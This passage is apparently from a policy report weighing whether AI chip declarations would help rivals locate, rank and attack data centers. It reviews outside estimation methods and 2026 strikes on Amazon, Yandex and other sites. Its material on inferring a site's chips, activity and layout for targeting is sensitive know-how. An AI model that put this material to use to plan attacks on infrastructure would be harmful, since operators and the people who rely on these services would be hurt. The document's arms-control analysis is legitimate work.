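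The inference is most likely to be wrong when an owner does something unusual, such as putting new chips into an old building. It also depends on sales data that are themselves estimates. Epoch AI acknowledges that some of its chip ownership figures come from its own analysis of data centers. To avoid circular reasoning, it leaves those figures out when it uses ownership data to analyze data centers.

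Some or all of a site's power may also go to hardware other than AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, notes that a facility's electrical load doesn't identify it as an AI site. Some cryptocurrency mines in the United States, for example, have capacities of up to 500 megawatts. Misidentification is a minor problem for a well-known AI campus, but the campus may also contain ordinary cloud servers, which a power estimate for the whole site would count as AI chips.

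### Huawei's campus at Horinger

The method can be applied without American permit files, as it was at Huawei's Horinger campus. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, counted cooling units on four finished buildings that seemed to be meant for AI and estimated 286 megawatts of IT power capacity. They judged that three of the four were running. In some images the cooling fans had colored "ghosts", a sign that the blades were moving, and another image seemed to show water vapor above a tower.

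The buildings would use all 286 megawatts if they were full, but apparently they are not. About 76% of racks across the wider Horinger development zone are reportedly in use, so Epoch AI scales its figures down to 170 megawatts for the three running buildings, or 216 with the fourth. The 76% is an average for the whole zone, and Huawei's own buildings could be fuller or emptier.

Cottier and Bye converted power to chip counts using estimates of Huawei's sales and the assumption that chips enter service four months after the sale. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. The total is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000, counting each 910C as roughly 0.76 H100-equivalents.

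Cottier and Bye consider the result plausible because it would mean that the campus had used about 11% of the 910C chips Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026. This check is sensible but not independent, because the same sales figures went into the estimate. Huawei has not published a chip count for the campus, so Cottier and Bye can't show how accurate the method is in China. They are candid about the uncertainty, and the top of their interval is almost four times the bottom.

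Even that is precise enough for a government to tell, without a declaration, whether Huawei's flagship campus rivals the largest American one. The report's main finding is that Horinger has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put the American site at 1.1 million H100-equivalents in August 2026, and even 141,000 would be only about an eighth of that.

If a declaration gave the type and number of chips in each cluster, a rival could replace an estimate of 36,000 to 141,000 with a single figure. A major power that already had an informant at the campus or Huawei's delivery records would gain less.

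### Would an exact count change an attacker's ranking?

Chip counts matter to an attacker only if they change a decision, such as which of two sites to treat as more important. The following calculation illustrates this with invented sites, and its result doesn't come from any of the sources.

Suppose that Epoch AI's errors in IT power are lognormal, which means that an estimate is as likely to be too high by a given factor as too low by the same factor. If 80% of estimates fall within a factor of 1.4, the natural logarithm of the error has a standard deviation of about 0.26. For the difference between two sites with independent errors, the standard deviation is √2 times as large, or 0.37. When the true sizes differ by a factor r, the chance that the smaller site gets the higher estimate is

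P(wrong order) = Φ(−ln r ÷ 0.37)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The first column of results below follows from this formula. For the second, half of the error variance is common to both sites. The third uses independent errors as wide as those in the Horinger estimate, which include the uncertainty about chips as well as power.

| True difference in size | Independent power errors | Half of the error shared | Errors as wide as Horinger's |
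|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 31% | 24% | 38% |
| 1.5 times | 14% | 6% | 24% |
| 2 times | 3% | less than 1% | 12% |

Outside estimates would therefore often rank sites of similar size in the wrong order, but would seldom do so for sites of very different size. The largest sites in Epoch AI's database are close in size, with each typically having about 1.2 to 1.3 times the IT power of the next. Exact chip counts would probably correct several positions in a ranking of these sites.

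Most of those corrections would help an attacker very little. If two sites differ by a factor of 1.2, an attacker who picks the wrong one gets a site that is a sixth smaller. A 31% chance of losing a sixth is an average loss of about 5% of the larger site's capacity. At a factor of 1.5, the possible loss is a third but the chance of it is only 14%, so the average is still about 5%. The average never goes much above that, because a wrong choice becomes less likely as the difference in size grows. With errors as wide as Horinger's, it peaks at about 8%. A planner with the exact figures would avoid this average loss.

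A ranking of sites by size is more reliable than the individual estimates suggest when those estimates share the same errors. If Epoch AI's model overstates every air-cooled chiller by 20%, all sites with such chillers look too large, but their order stays the same. Buildings with the same owner, design and opening date probably share most of their errors. That advantage is lost when two sites have different cooling systems, because a mistake like the one at Fairwater would affect only one of them.

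Errors shared across sites make an estimate of the national total less accurate. If ten equal sites had independent errors, overestimates and underestimates would partly cancel out, and the total would typically be off by about 8%. If half of the error variance were common to all ten, the total would typically be off by about 20%, and mapping more sites would barely reduce that error. A full set of declared counts would improve a rival's knowledge of the total more than its knowledge of how the sites rank.

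Uncertainty about chip types can distort a ranking by computing capacity more than errors in estimating power. Google's three operating buildings at Omaha would rank equally by power alone, but Epoch AI estimates that the newest has almost three times the computing capacity of the oldest. A rival could rank them correctly without any disclosure from Google by making the usual assumption that newer buildings hold newer chips. That assumption would fail if an owner had refitted old halls, or had bought chips from several suppliers without disclosing where it installed each kind. In those cases, a rival would learn more from the declared chip type than from the declared number, since it could already estimate the number roughly from the power.

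Even exact figures go out of date quickly at a growing site. Colossus 1 went from about 100,000 H100-equivalents in early September 2024 to 200,000 in mid-February 2025. At that pace, a site grows by about 45% in 90 days, the longest interval between updates in the MIRI draft. Just before an update, the last declared count could be as far off as a typical satellite estimate, unless notices of chip transfers had updated it.

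## Can outsiders tell which buildings hold the frontier chips, and how they are laid out?

Outsiders can usually tell which buildings on a known campus hold AI chips. They often have to guess which chips a building holds and who uses them, and they can see almost nothing of the interior once the roof is on. An attacker who had only a chip count for the whole campus would still need to work out which buildings hold AI chips, which hold the newest ones, which developer uses them, and how the halls, racks and networks inside are arranged.

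### Telling AI buildings from their neighbors

On a campus built for AI, outsiders can find the buildings that hold the chips largely by elimination. These data halls are the largest buildings, with cooling units and generators beside them. According to the Federation of American Scientists, offices are much smaller and usually near an entrance or parking lot, and a building as large as a data hall but surrounded only by trucks and loading areas is probably a warehouse.

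Amazon's standard building, which has no obvious cooling fans outside, is harder to classify. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* describes an Indiana campus with 18 operating buildings and an estimated gigawatt of IT power. Amazon cools it directly with air. In October 2025 the head of Amazon's cloud business said about 500,000 of the company's own Trainium2 chips were running there. Epoch AI thinks they were all in the first seven buildings, or roughly 71,000 chips per building. From above, such a building appears as a roof with chimneys and some backup generators, and an ordinary cloud data center of the same design could look much the same.

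Outsiders know that New Carlisle is an AI campus largely because Amazon has talked about it. If Amazon had kept quiet, a rival could probably have seen that the buildings were data centers but would have had trouble telling whether they held AI chips. A register limited to AI data centers would show whether they did.

Outsiders can also miss that separate sites belong to one cluster. New Carlisle is part of Project Rainier, a cluster that Amazon built for the AI developer Anthropic. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, reported that the cluster spans Indiana, Mississippi and Pennsylvania, and that nobody had previously reported the Pennsylvania location. The buildings there were presumably already visible, but it took an inside source to connect them publicly with Project Rainier.

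### Which buildings are running

A finished hall may not have its servers yet. Epoch AI's entry for Stargate Abilene gives the date each building became fully operational, but the evidence for those dates varies a good deal between buildings.

| Building | Estimated date | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | September 2025 | The site's developer, Crusoe, announced that the first phase was live, and the exterior looked finished |
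| 2 | December 2025 | A state filing gave this completion date, and a January image fits it |
| 3 and 4 | May 2026 | Both looked complete in March, but Oracle's statement in April implied that only two buildings were running |
| 5 and 6 | September 2026 | Oracle told investors that it had delivered six of the eight buildings |
| 7 and 8 | November 2026 | Epoch AI extrapolated from the schedule of the earlier buildings |

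An analyst who looked only at the equipment would have been wrong about Buildings 3 and 4 in March. One hint was that fewer cars were parked beside them than beside the first two buildings. Epoch AI estimated the timing for Buildings 7 and 8 by judging that Building 8 in March looked roughly like Building 3 had the previous September, then adding the seven months Building 3 took from that point. The entry's latest sharp image is from July, so a quarter of the campus's estimated capacity depends on assuming that the last two buildings kept to the usual schedule.

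Heat is more direct evidence that a building is running. The monitoring company SynMax flew a drone with a thermal camera over Abilene in late 2025. Its *Vulcan Weekly Research* reported that all the cooling units SynMax examined at the first two buildings were warm. It also cited an industry source saying that both buildings were online by July 31, almost five months before Epoch AI's date for the second. Part of the gap may come from differing definitions, since a hall can start up long before it is full.

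SynMax went too far in calling the heat definitive evidence of AI work on a particular Nvidia server. The camera showed only that something in the buildings was using a lot of power, and the server model came from company statements. SatVu (2025), a British company, described a thermal satellite image with 3.5-meter resolution that distinguished the active parts of a large Texas data center from the dormant ones. A bitcoin mining company owns that data center, so heat alone doesn't establish that a building is being used for AI.

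A rival no longer needs a spy satellite to get thermal images. Customers can order 3.5-meter thermal images of places anywhere in the world, according to UP42's sales page *SatVu*, which includes a sample image of a data center in Abilene. Free images are much coarser. Friedland (2025) found that a data center in Atlanta was visibly hotter than its surroundings in thermal data from the American satellite Landsat 8, but each thermal pixel is about 100 meters wide, so the method suits whole sites better than single halls. Scher and Thiergart suggest that infrared satellites might also identify a working data center by its temperature, which may stay within a narrow range all day.

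A power plant's exhaust can show that the data center it supplies is busy, even when the plant is off-site. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) used a NASA instrument to track rising emissions from the gas plant that supplies Colossus 2. The instrument's hourly measurements can show how hard the plant is working, but they can't distinguish one data hall from another because each pixel covers about nine square kilometers.

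Thermal satellites would be as useful to a rival for observing data centers in China or the Gulf as for those in Texas. A drone has to fly near the site, and a foreign research group is unlikely to get permission to do that at a Chinese campus. A state might instead have an informant count the data halls that are running.

### Which chips, and for whom

Public researchers can often name the companies that own and use the chips. In a version of its database with 96 sites, Epoch AI named the owner of the chips at 86 and the AI developers using them at 71. It named a user for 65% of individual batches of chips. Epoch AI labels these names as confident, likely or speculative, so the totals include some guesses. For example, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* lists the Emirati company G42 only as the likely owner of the chips for a planned one-gigawatt site.

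Epoch AI's estimates of chip types can change abruptly. Its log of database changes, *AI data centers updates*, shows that on November 6, 2026, it revised the chips listed for Huawei's campus in Wuhu, in eastern China. It replaced about 100,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips with a mix of four types, including the older 910B and about 84,000 of Nvidia's H20s, which Nvidia designed to comply with American export controls. The campus's estimated computing capacity fell from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents, while its estimated power barely changed, from 199 to 197 megawatts. If the new estimate is right, the old one overstated the site's computing capacity by more than 80%.

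Outdoor equipment sometimes hints at which generation of chips a building holds. At Abilene, Epoch AI noticed that later buildings had slightly larger chillers but otherwise the same design, which suggested the same number of servers with a little more power in each. That would fit Nvidia's B300, whose sales were growing at the time. This evidence is weak, because Oracle later reported 618 megawatts for six buildings, or 103 megawatts each, which matches Crusoe's earlier figure. The newer buildings may therefore not draw more power. The distinction also matters little for a ranking, because Epoch AI attributes about the same computing capacity to a building with either generation of chip.

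Outsiders cannot identify who uses the chips just by knowing who owns them. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that OpenAI and Anthropic rent the vast majority of their computing capacity from cloud companies. Google owns its chips but divides them among its AI lab DeepMind, other parts of the company and outside customers. Neighboring buildings may also serve competitors. OpenAI dropped a planned expansion at Abilene, and Microsoft took over the adjacent 900-megawatt site, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand*.

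Colossus 1 changed users in 2026 with no obvious sign from outside. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reported that in May SpaceX, which had acquired xAI, agreed to give Anthropic the site's entire capacity of more than 220,000 chips, while xAI continued to use Colossus 2. In June Epoch AI found no major changes to the site since February, apart from new solar panels next to it. A rival could have learned of the handover from the news, but not from even a perfect set of images. A register of chip owners would also have missed it, because it would have listed SpaceX both before and after.

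Many rental deals stay secret, and some companies behind new projects hide their identities. Kainz (2025), in *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans*, describes a landowner who was offered limited information about a proposed data center in exchange for signing a non-disclosure agreement that didn't name the company. Developers may also try to keep parts of their applications out of public files. The AI Now Institute's *Public Disclosure Laws* recommends that states stop them from withholding such information as trade secrets.

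Sales data also don't show which buildings hold the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* cites Epoch AI figures that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips only as far as the companies that own them. A declaration that listed chips by building would add their locations, even for the companies whose purchases outsiders follow most closely.

### The inside of a hall

Satellites can't see through a roof, but the Federation of American Scientists points out that images taken before the roof goes on can show a hall's foundations, from which an analyst might estimate how many rows of racks it will hold. The Federation presents this as a possibility, not a tested method, and an analyst would need sharp images from the right months. At Khazna's Ajman data center, builders were still laying foundations in early April 2025 and had made significant progress on the roof by mid-November.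 Google Earth has at least four images from that period that are sharper than the free Sentinel-2 ones.

At Ajman, though, the owner had already made the basic layout public. When Khazna announced the project in October 2024, it described a 100,000-square-meter site with 20 data halls of 5 megawatts each, and the UAE government published the same figures. In February 2026, according to Channel Post MEA's *Khazna Awarded Tier III Certification for Ajman Data Center in UAE*, the company repeated them and added that the halls would have liquid cooling. Using the B200s and overheads from the Abilene example, an outsider could calculate from these figures that each hall would have room for about 2,400 chips, or 33 racks of 72. The announcements don't give the type of chip, how the network connects the halls, or which customer will use which hall.

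Khazna changed its schedule but not its description of the design. It first expected the site to operate by the third quarter of 2025, which the Federation considered too ambitious because most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. Khazna made its claim about finished steel structures, which satellite images contradicted, in April 2025. That month it also said an initial phase would be complete in December 2026. S&P Global (2025) later reported that the site should open by the second half of 2026.

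American permit files can contain more detail. The air permit application for the first two Abilene buildings includes blueprints. A separate state filing describes four data halls and an administrative office at Building 2. If the halls share the building's IT power equally, each would have about 26 megawatts. These documents show the companies' plans, which can change before or after construction. An outsider would probably need a different source to learn which racks hold which chips or how the network connects them.

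Inspections could reveal a data center's layout. Baker and colleagues suggest checking data centers for hidden rooms that could hold undeclared chips, and using cameras to make sure nobody removes or tampers with declared ones. To protect the layout, negotiators could let inspectors confirm that a hall matched its plans without passing the plans or the camera footage to the other side.

### When would the layout matter?

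An attacker who only wants to shut a site down temporarily needs to know little about its interior. A data center can't run without power and cooling, and much of the equipment for both is outside and visible in satellite images. A floor plan would add little to what such an attacker could already see, and a list of chip types would add nothing.

The interior would matter more to an attacker who wanted to destroy particular hardware. At Colossus 1, the chips are in a converted Electrolux factory, where xAI added an estimated 30,000 B200s to the older H100s and H200s. The B200s make up 13% of the chips but more than a quarter of the computing capacity. Outsiders know roughly how many of each type there are, but not where in the building they are. On a campus where each building has only one generation of chips, a declaration of which chips are in each building would be enough to locate the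 newest ones.

Sabotage by insiders or through computer networks would also depend more on inside knowledge. Perrigo, in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, covered a 2025 report by the consulting firm Gladstone AI that found leading American data centers vulnerable to sabotage and spying. But a register would be a poor source for either kind of saboteur, because an employee can already see much of the layout, and an intruder in the owner's systems would probably find more detailed and more current records than a quarterly declaration.

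A rival may learn something new from the links between chips, which the MIRI register would list. Outsiders have few ways to find out which halls or sites form one cluster, as the unreported Pennsylvania part of Project Rainier suggests. To limit this risk, states could leave the exact connections out of the register and let inspectors check them on site.

### What a declaration would add, and for how long

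A declaration would add most to a rival's knowledge of which chips each building holds. It would add little about which buildings on a well-known campus are AI halls, except where the owner uses the same design for ordinary computing. It would reveal little about the interior unless the agreement required plans or details of links. It would show who uses the chips only if the parties also declared who rents them.

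A false declaration would also be hardest to catch from above if it concerned chip types. Scher and colleagues expect satellites and aircraft to reveal major discrepancies between declared and actual infrastructure. Those would include an undeclared building, but might not include older chips declared as newer ones, or the reverse. To establish the chip type, a rival would have to inspect the site, use its own intelligence sources or trust the owner's declaration.

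The floor plan of a finished hall may stay much the same for years, and the types of chip in it can last fairly long too. Epoch AI's June 2026 entry for Colossus 1 still included H100s, about 21 months after the site reached a capacity of 100,000 H100-equivalents. A declaration from September 2024 would still have been right about the H100s but would have left out the H200s and B200s that xAI added later.

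A list goes out of date sooner when new buildings open. Epoch AI estimates that Abilene went from four operating buildings to eight between late May and early November 2026. It expects another 14 buildings at New Carlisle in early 2028 and assumes they will hold Trainium3, the successor to the chips there now. A data center's users can change even faster. Anthropic, for example, was due to get access to Colossus 1 within a month of the announcement.

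A declaration of which buildings are running might not be much more current than a free database. Oracle announced the delivery of Abilene's fifth and sixth buildings on September 10, and Epoch AI's log shows the change on October 28, 48 days later. If states updated their declarations only every 90 days, without notices of chip transfers in between, the entries would be 45 days old on average.

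## What does the record of attacks on data centers in 2026 show?

Armed forces found and disabled several large data centers in 2026, although no state had filed a compute declaration that could have guided them. CEOBS's *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026) cites an NBC News count of 27 attacks by October 17 and calls it conservative. Most of the reported attacks were part of either Russia's war with Ukraine or Iran's war with the United States and Israel.

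Russia fired cruise missiles at Ukrainian government data centers in 2022. The first documented military operation to deliberately target commercial data centers took place on March 1, 2026, according to *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR).

### Amazon's sites in the Gulf

Before dawn that day, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates that belong to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Attacks that morning also damaged a third AWS site, in Bahrain.

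AWS customers choose the region where the company stores their data, so it was already public that Amazon had data centers in both countries. How Iran learned which buildings to hit is not public, but a private company could evidently find some of them. SynMax, the monitoring firm that flew a drone over Abilene, compared satellite pictures of selected data centers in the two countries from March 1 and 2, including one that it labeled as Amazon's. SynMax's *Ground Truth* reports changes at only one site. The comparison is a weak test of the damage because the drones struck before dawn on March 1, so the earlier picture may already have shown it.

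AWS divides each region into "availability zones", which are separate enough that one fault shouldn't stop them all. The strikes took two of the three Emirati zones offline for more than 24 hours. *The world’s internet infrastructure is under threat* (Inverarity, 2026) lists some of the customers affected. Two large banks had intermittent failures in mobile and phone banking, two payment firms reported disruption, and the taxi and delivery company Careem took 48 hours to fully restore its services.

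In April the outage spread to a second zone in Bahrain, which took that whole region offline. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that AWS told customers on September 15 that it could not recover anything they had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the Emirati zones. Most customers had already moved elsewhere.

Iran may not have known what the Bahrain site was used for. Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) quotes Iran's Fars News Agency as saying the strike was meant to "identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. Taken literally, this means Iran attacked first and hoped to learn the site's function afterward, though the translation may be inexact. The US military runs some of its work on AWS, but no outsider has established whether the strikes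 affected any of it. Researchers at Just Security, quoted in Asia Times' *What Iran's Amazon data center attacks reveal about modern war* (2026), doubted that any military data was there. US rules require cloud companies to keep such data in the United States or on Defense Department bases unless specially authorized.

A chip register would not have answered Iran's question, because it would list owners and not users.

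Iran may not have aimed at the Bahrain building. Fars called the attack deliberate, but AWS described a drone strike "in close proximity", and *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, attributes the damage to debris. The drones hit the two Emirati sites directly, so those strikes are better evidence that Iran could locate particular data centers.

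Iran itself lost a data center soon afterward. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* describes a March 11 strike on one in Tehran linked to Bank Sepah, which held salary data.

### The Oracle claim and the Stargate video

On April 2 Iran claimed to have struck an Oracle data center in Dubai. Dubai's media office denied it the same day, and The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026) treats the condition of the site as disputed. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, state that an attack damaged it but don't discuss the denial. The episode is good evidence only that Iran knew Oracle had a data center in the city, which Oracle's cloud customers there would also have known.

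The next day a general in Iran's Revolutionary Guards released a video about Stargate UAE, the campus being built for OpenAI and its partners in the desert south of Abu Dhabi. The video opens on a blurred satellite view, then switches to sharp night-vision footage of the campus. The caption reads "Nothing stays hidden to our sight, though hidden by Google." The general threatened to destroy the campus if the United States carried out President Trump's threat to bomb Iranian power and desalination plants.

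The campus's owners had been advertising it for months when the caption presented it as a secret that Iran had uncovered. The Next Web had described a site of about 19 square kilometers, with a first phase of 200 megawatts due by the end of 2026 and an eventual capacity of one gigawatt. It had also named the builder, the operators, the type of Nvidia chip and the expected cost of more than $30 billion. The footage adds little to the evidence on whether Iran could find the site, but it may show that Iran could watch construction closely, if Iran took it recently and by its own means.

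The public information about the chips was much less reliable. The same article repeats an unconfirmed report that the campus "houses" up to 500,000 Nvidia chips, although the campus had not yet opened. At the chip power and overheads Epoch AI uses for Nvidia's B300, a 200-megawatt first phase could power about 80,000 chips, and the full gigawatt about 400,000. An attacker who believed the report would have overestimated the number of chips in the first phase roughly sixfold. A declaration would have corrected that figure, but probably not until the chips arrived.

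Iran had not carried out the threat when Small Wars Journal's *Iran’s Stargate Threat* (2026) discussed it on April 9, shortly after a ceasefire. In October, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* noted that the plan for the campus was reportedly under review, and that Iran's security chief had just warned that data centers would be targets again if fighting resumed. To make threats like these, Iran needed to know where the sites were and that their owners valued them, but not how many chips they held.

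### The July strike in Bahrain

In July the Revolutionary Guards claimed to have hit two more Amazon data centers in Bahrain, this time with missiles, and released sharp satellite pictures of heavy damage through the news agency Tasnim. The attackers' own pictures are weak evidence on their own, but OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show* summarizes a Bloomberg report that independent Sentinel-2 images support the claim. Sentinel-2 images are free and sharp enough to confirm serious damage to a large building.

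Iran's stated reason was that Amazon supported the US military's use of AI, according to The New York Sun's *Tech Companies Increasingly Targeted as Satellite Images Back Up Latest Claims*. As in March, the stated reason concerned who used the computers.

AWS's whole Bahrain region had gone offline in April, so it is unclear what stopped working in July. If the region was still down, the missiles interrupted no service, though they may have destroyed equipment that Amazon had hoped to repair. Iran could have learned of the April outage from Amazon's public status page. Cloud companies tell customers within hours which zones are down, far sooner than an outage would appear in a quarterly declaration.

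### Russia's strikes on Ukrainian data centers

Russia began a campaign against Ukrainian data centers in September. Between late that month and October 8, it damaged or destroyed data centers belonging to at least eight companies, according to Meduza's *Ukraine hit a data center operated by the Russian tech giant Yandex*. The strikes, which Russia's Defense Ministry called a "forced digital detox," targeted facilities of Cosmonova and Datagroup, among others.

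These attacks are weaker evidence than the others of how much information an attacker needs. Companies that rent out servers usually advertise their data centers, but it isn't clear how much about these buildings was public, or whether Russia looked for others and missed them. Russia also has spy satellites and had been at war with Ukraine for more than four years, so it could have drawn on much more than advertisements. The campaign does show that a major military power could find a series of commercial sites in a few weeks without a list from their owners.

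### Ukraine's strikes on Yandex

Ukrainian drones struck three of Yandex's six data centers in four nights. Yandex runs Russia's main search engine and one of its largest cloud services. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) reports that Kyiv called the attacks a response to Russia's.

| Site | Night of the strike | What was public beforehand | Immediate result |
|---|---|---|---|
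| Sasovo | October 7–8 | Open since 2014; home of two of Yandex's three supercomputers | Complete shutdown |
| Kaluga | October 8–9 | Planned racks and power, opening date, size of the grid connection | Several modules out of action |
| Vladimir | October 10–11 | Home of the third supercomputer | Complete shutdown |

Yandex and local authorities had published many details of the company's Kaluga data center before it was attacked, but not a count of its hardware. The Insider's *Drones attack two Yandex data centers in two days* (2026) reports that Yandex announced a design with more than 3,800 server racks and 63 megawatts. City documents recorded that the first phase opened in December 2023, and the national grid operator reported a connection of up to 49 megawatts in October 2024. Yandex had not disclosed how many servers it had installed by the time of the attack. A declaration would have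 supplied that number, but the attackers evidently didn't need it.

All these sites would be small by the standards of frontier AI. Yandex described the 63-megawatt design as one and a half times the size of its most powerful data center in 2022, which implies that none of the others then exceeded about 42 megawatts. Still, they were well known and among the most important data centers in Russia.

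Yandex's search, email, payment and taxi services failed or became unreliable after the drone strikes, as did the websites of other companies that rented its servers. Yandex's cloud business had about 64,000 customers by the middle of the year. The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026) found problems in at least six countries and cites an estimate that replacement equipment could take six months to arrive. The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) reports that Yandex later restored about 97% of the affected cloud customers' data and declared the rest lost.

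After the third strike, Ukraine hit a data center that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was still building, and by October 23 drones had also hit a server farm of the social network VKontakte, as Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026) reports.

### The machine-tool factory at Sasovo

The Yandex data center at Sasovo is, of the sites attacked in 2026, the most similar to the AI facilities that a compute declaration would list. It was also one of the least obvious from above, because it occupied part of the former Sasta machine-tool factory, in a small town in the Ryazan region southeast of Moscow. Someone searching satellite pictures for a purpose-built campus could easily have dismissed it as an old factory.

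But nobody needed to find it that way, because Yandex had said in 2021 that Sasovo housed two of its three supercomputers, both built with Nvidia's A100 chips, according to The Insider's *Ukrainian drones hit Yandex site in first major attack* (2026). The company used them to train its language model, YandexGPT. The Council on Foreign Relations article cites a Yandex announcement for the location of all three machines. The announcement celebrated their places in the ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, as any company would if it wanted customers and engineers to know what it had built.

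Yandex also tried to hide the site on its own maps. On the day of the first strike, the independent outlet Verstka found that Yandex Maps blurred four of the company's cloud data centers, including Sasovo and Kaluga, and that a search for their addresses did not identify them as data centers. Nobody outside the company knows when the blurring began. It could have achieved very little, because the 2021 announcement was still public and other companies' maps showed the same ground. A state withholding a site from a future register would have the same problem if the owner had already publicized it.

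The supercomputers were small. The Insider puts their combined speed at 50.36 petaflops. If that figure counts 64-bit operations, as supercomputer rankings do, matching it would take at least 2,600 A100s at their theoretical peak, and more in practice. An A100 has about a third of an H100's capacity for AI work, so the three machines together probably had roughly 1,000 H100-equivalents, about a thousandth of the capacity of Stargate Abilene.

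Scher and colleagues thought it unclear whether intelligence agencies could find clusters of 1,000 chips. Sasovo doesn't really test this, because the owner had said where its clusters were and kept them inside a much larger ordinary data center. But it does show that a cluster's size can be a poor indicator of how secret it is.

At Sasovo, the most useful thing a declaration would have added might have been a current date. An attacker who relied on the 2021 announcement had to assume that Yandex had not moved the machines in five years. A declaration would have confirmed that they were still there, given the exact number of chips and perhaps shown which part of the old factory held them. These details would have mattered to an attacker who wanted to destroy the A100s, which Russia cannot easily replace under Western export controls.

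This was probably not Ukraine's purpose. On the second night, Ukraine hit Yandex's largest data center, Kaluga, which held none of the three supercomputers. Kyiv described the attacks as retaliation, and the choice of sites fits an attempt to disrupt Russian digital services at least as well as an attempt to set back Russian AI. Ukraine may have seen the supercomputers as a bonus.

It is also uncertain what happened to the three machines. Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex's data centers could set back Russia's AI development* (2026), an article from the science news site T-invariant, reports that all three are out of service indefinitely. Four specialists interviewed by T-invariant were convinced that the damage was serious. Three days earlier, The Insider considered it unclear whether the machines were damaged at all, and Yandex declined to tell Reuters about the two at Sasovo. A fire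 is much easier to observe than its effect on the chips. NASA's public fire map showed the blaze at the factory shortly after 2 a.m., and Yandex's status page listed the zone associated with Sasovo as completely unavailable, but neither could show whether an A100 still worked. Under an agreement with regular updates, Russia would eventually have had to declare its losses. An attacker could thus learn from declarations how well a strike had succeeded, but only if the agreement survived the strike, which seems unlikely.

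### What follows for declarations

None of these attackers had a compute declaration to consult, so an attacker does not need one to find and disable a large data center. This conclusion holds regardless of how Iran, Russia or Ukraine chose their targets. It is also consistent with the public record for the sites with a documented history, since Yandex, the Emirati companies and local officials had already published the sites' existence, their town or district, and often their power capacity.

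A shortage of known targets doesn't seem to have limited Iran's attacks either. Small Wars Journal reports that CSIS, a Washington think tank, found that Iran's target list had grown in March to 29 technology facilities in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE. Known and claimed Iranian strikes on data centers number well under half that. Some of the 29 may not have been data centers, and Iran may have hit others that nobody reported. Still, the gap suggests that weapons, air defenses and politics limited Iran more than a lack of known targets did, and a longer list would not have eased any of those limits.

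A declaration might still have helped the attackers, though these cases are not enough to tell whether it would have. An attacker can succeed with poor information and still do more damage with better information. With a full register, Iran might have chosen sites with more valuable hardware, and Ukraine might have learned of AI clusters that no Russian company had announced.

The record also does not show that open sources were enough. Iran had its own satellite images, and Ukraine may have had informants, intercepted messages or help from allies. Neither country has explained how it selected its targets. Secret intelligence could have supplied a crucial detail at Sasovo, such as which end of the factory Yandex was using, without leaving any trace in the published record.

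Like Epoch AI's map, the record of attacks can't show how often someone looked for a data center and didn't find it. If Iran had most wanted to hit a building where the US military did its computing, but couldn't locate it and struck Amazon's cloud data centers instead, the record would look the same as it does now.

Most of the data centers hit in 2026 were general cloud facilities, and none was a frontier campus of hundreds of megawatts. The evidence about location should still apply to frontier campuses, because a gigawatt campus is even easier to find than the sites that Yandex and Amazon lost. The cases provide almost no evidence about chip types or the arrangement of halls, because the attackers wanted to punish or coerce and did not need details of the hardware.

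No attacker tried to destroy all of a rival's frontier capacity. The sites that Ukraine hit in October held roughly 11% of Russia's data center capacity, according to The Moscow Times, and three of Yandex's six data centers were not hit. Ukraine hit a larger share of Russia's AI capacity, since the Yandex sites it struck housed what Meduza calls the most powerful and the third most powerful of Russia's publicly disclosed supercomputers. That ranking leaves out any machines whose owners did not announce them. Ukraine could retaliate without knowing about such machines, but it would have needed to know about them to destroy all of Russia's frontier capacity.

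## How do small and hidden sites change the answer?

AI chips can be missing from public maps because nobody has looked for them or because their owner has hidden them. A small site, below about 100 megawatts, may operate openly in an ordinary building without attracting attention. The owner of a covert site conceals it and would leave it out of any declaration. A declaration would directly show a rival the small sites above the reporting threshold, but it could expose a covert site only indirectly, through chips and buildings that the declaration doesn't account for.

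### Small sites and the reporting threshold

An H100 needs about 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server, network and cooling. A 100-megawatt site can run about 77,000 of them. The MIRI draft would apply from 16 chips, which need only about 21 kilowatts. *How to Catch a GPU* lists some other proposals with limits in between, equivalent to about 100 H100s for a licensing scheme by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and about 1,000 for one by the physicist Anthony Aguirre.

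| Threshold in H100s | Power | Where it appears | What shows from outside | Clusters of this size that would equal Stargate Abilene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101,000 | 131 MW | Executive Order 14110 | Large power lines and cooling equipment | 10 |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | First day of registration under the MIRI draft | Cooling towers or large chillers on a fairly small building | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | Aguirre | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 1,000 |
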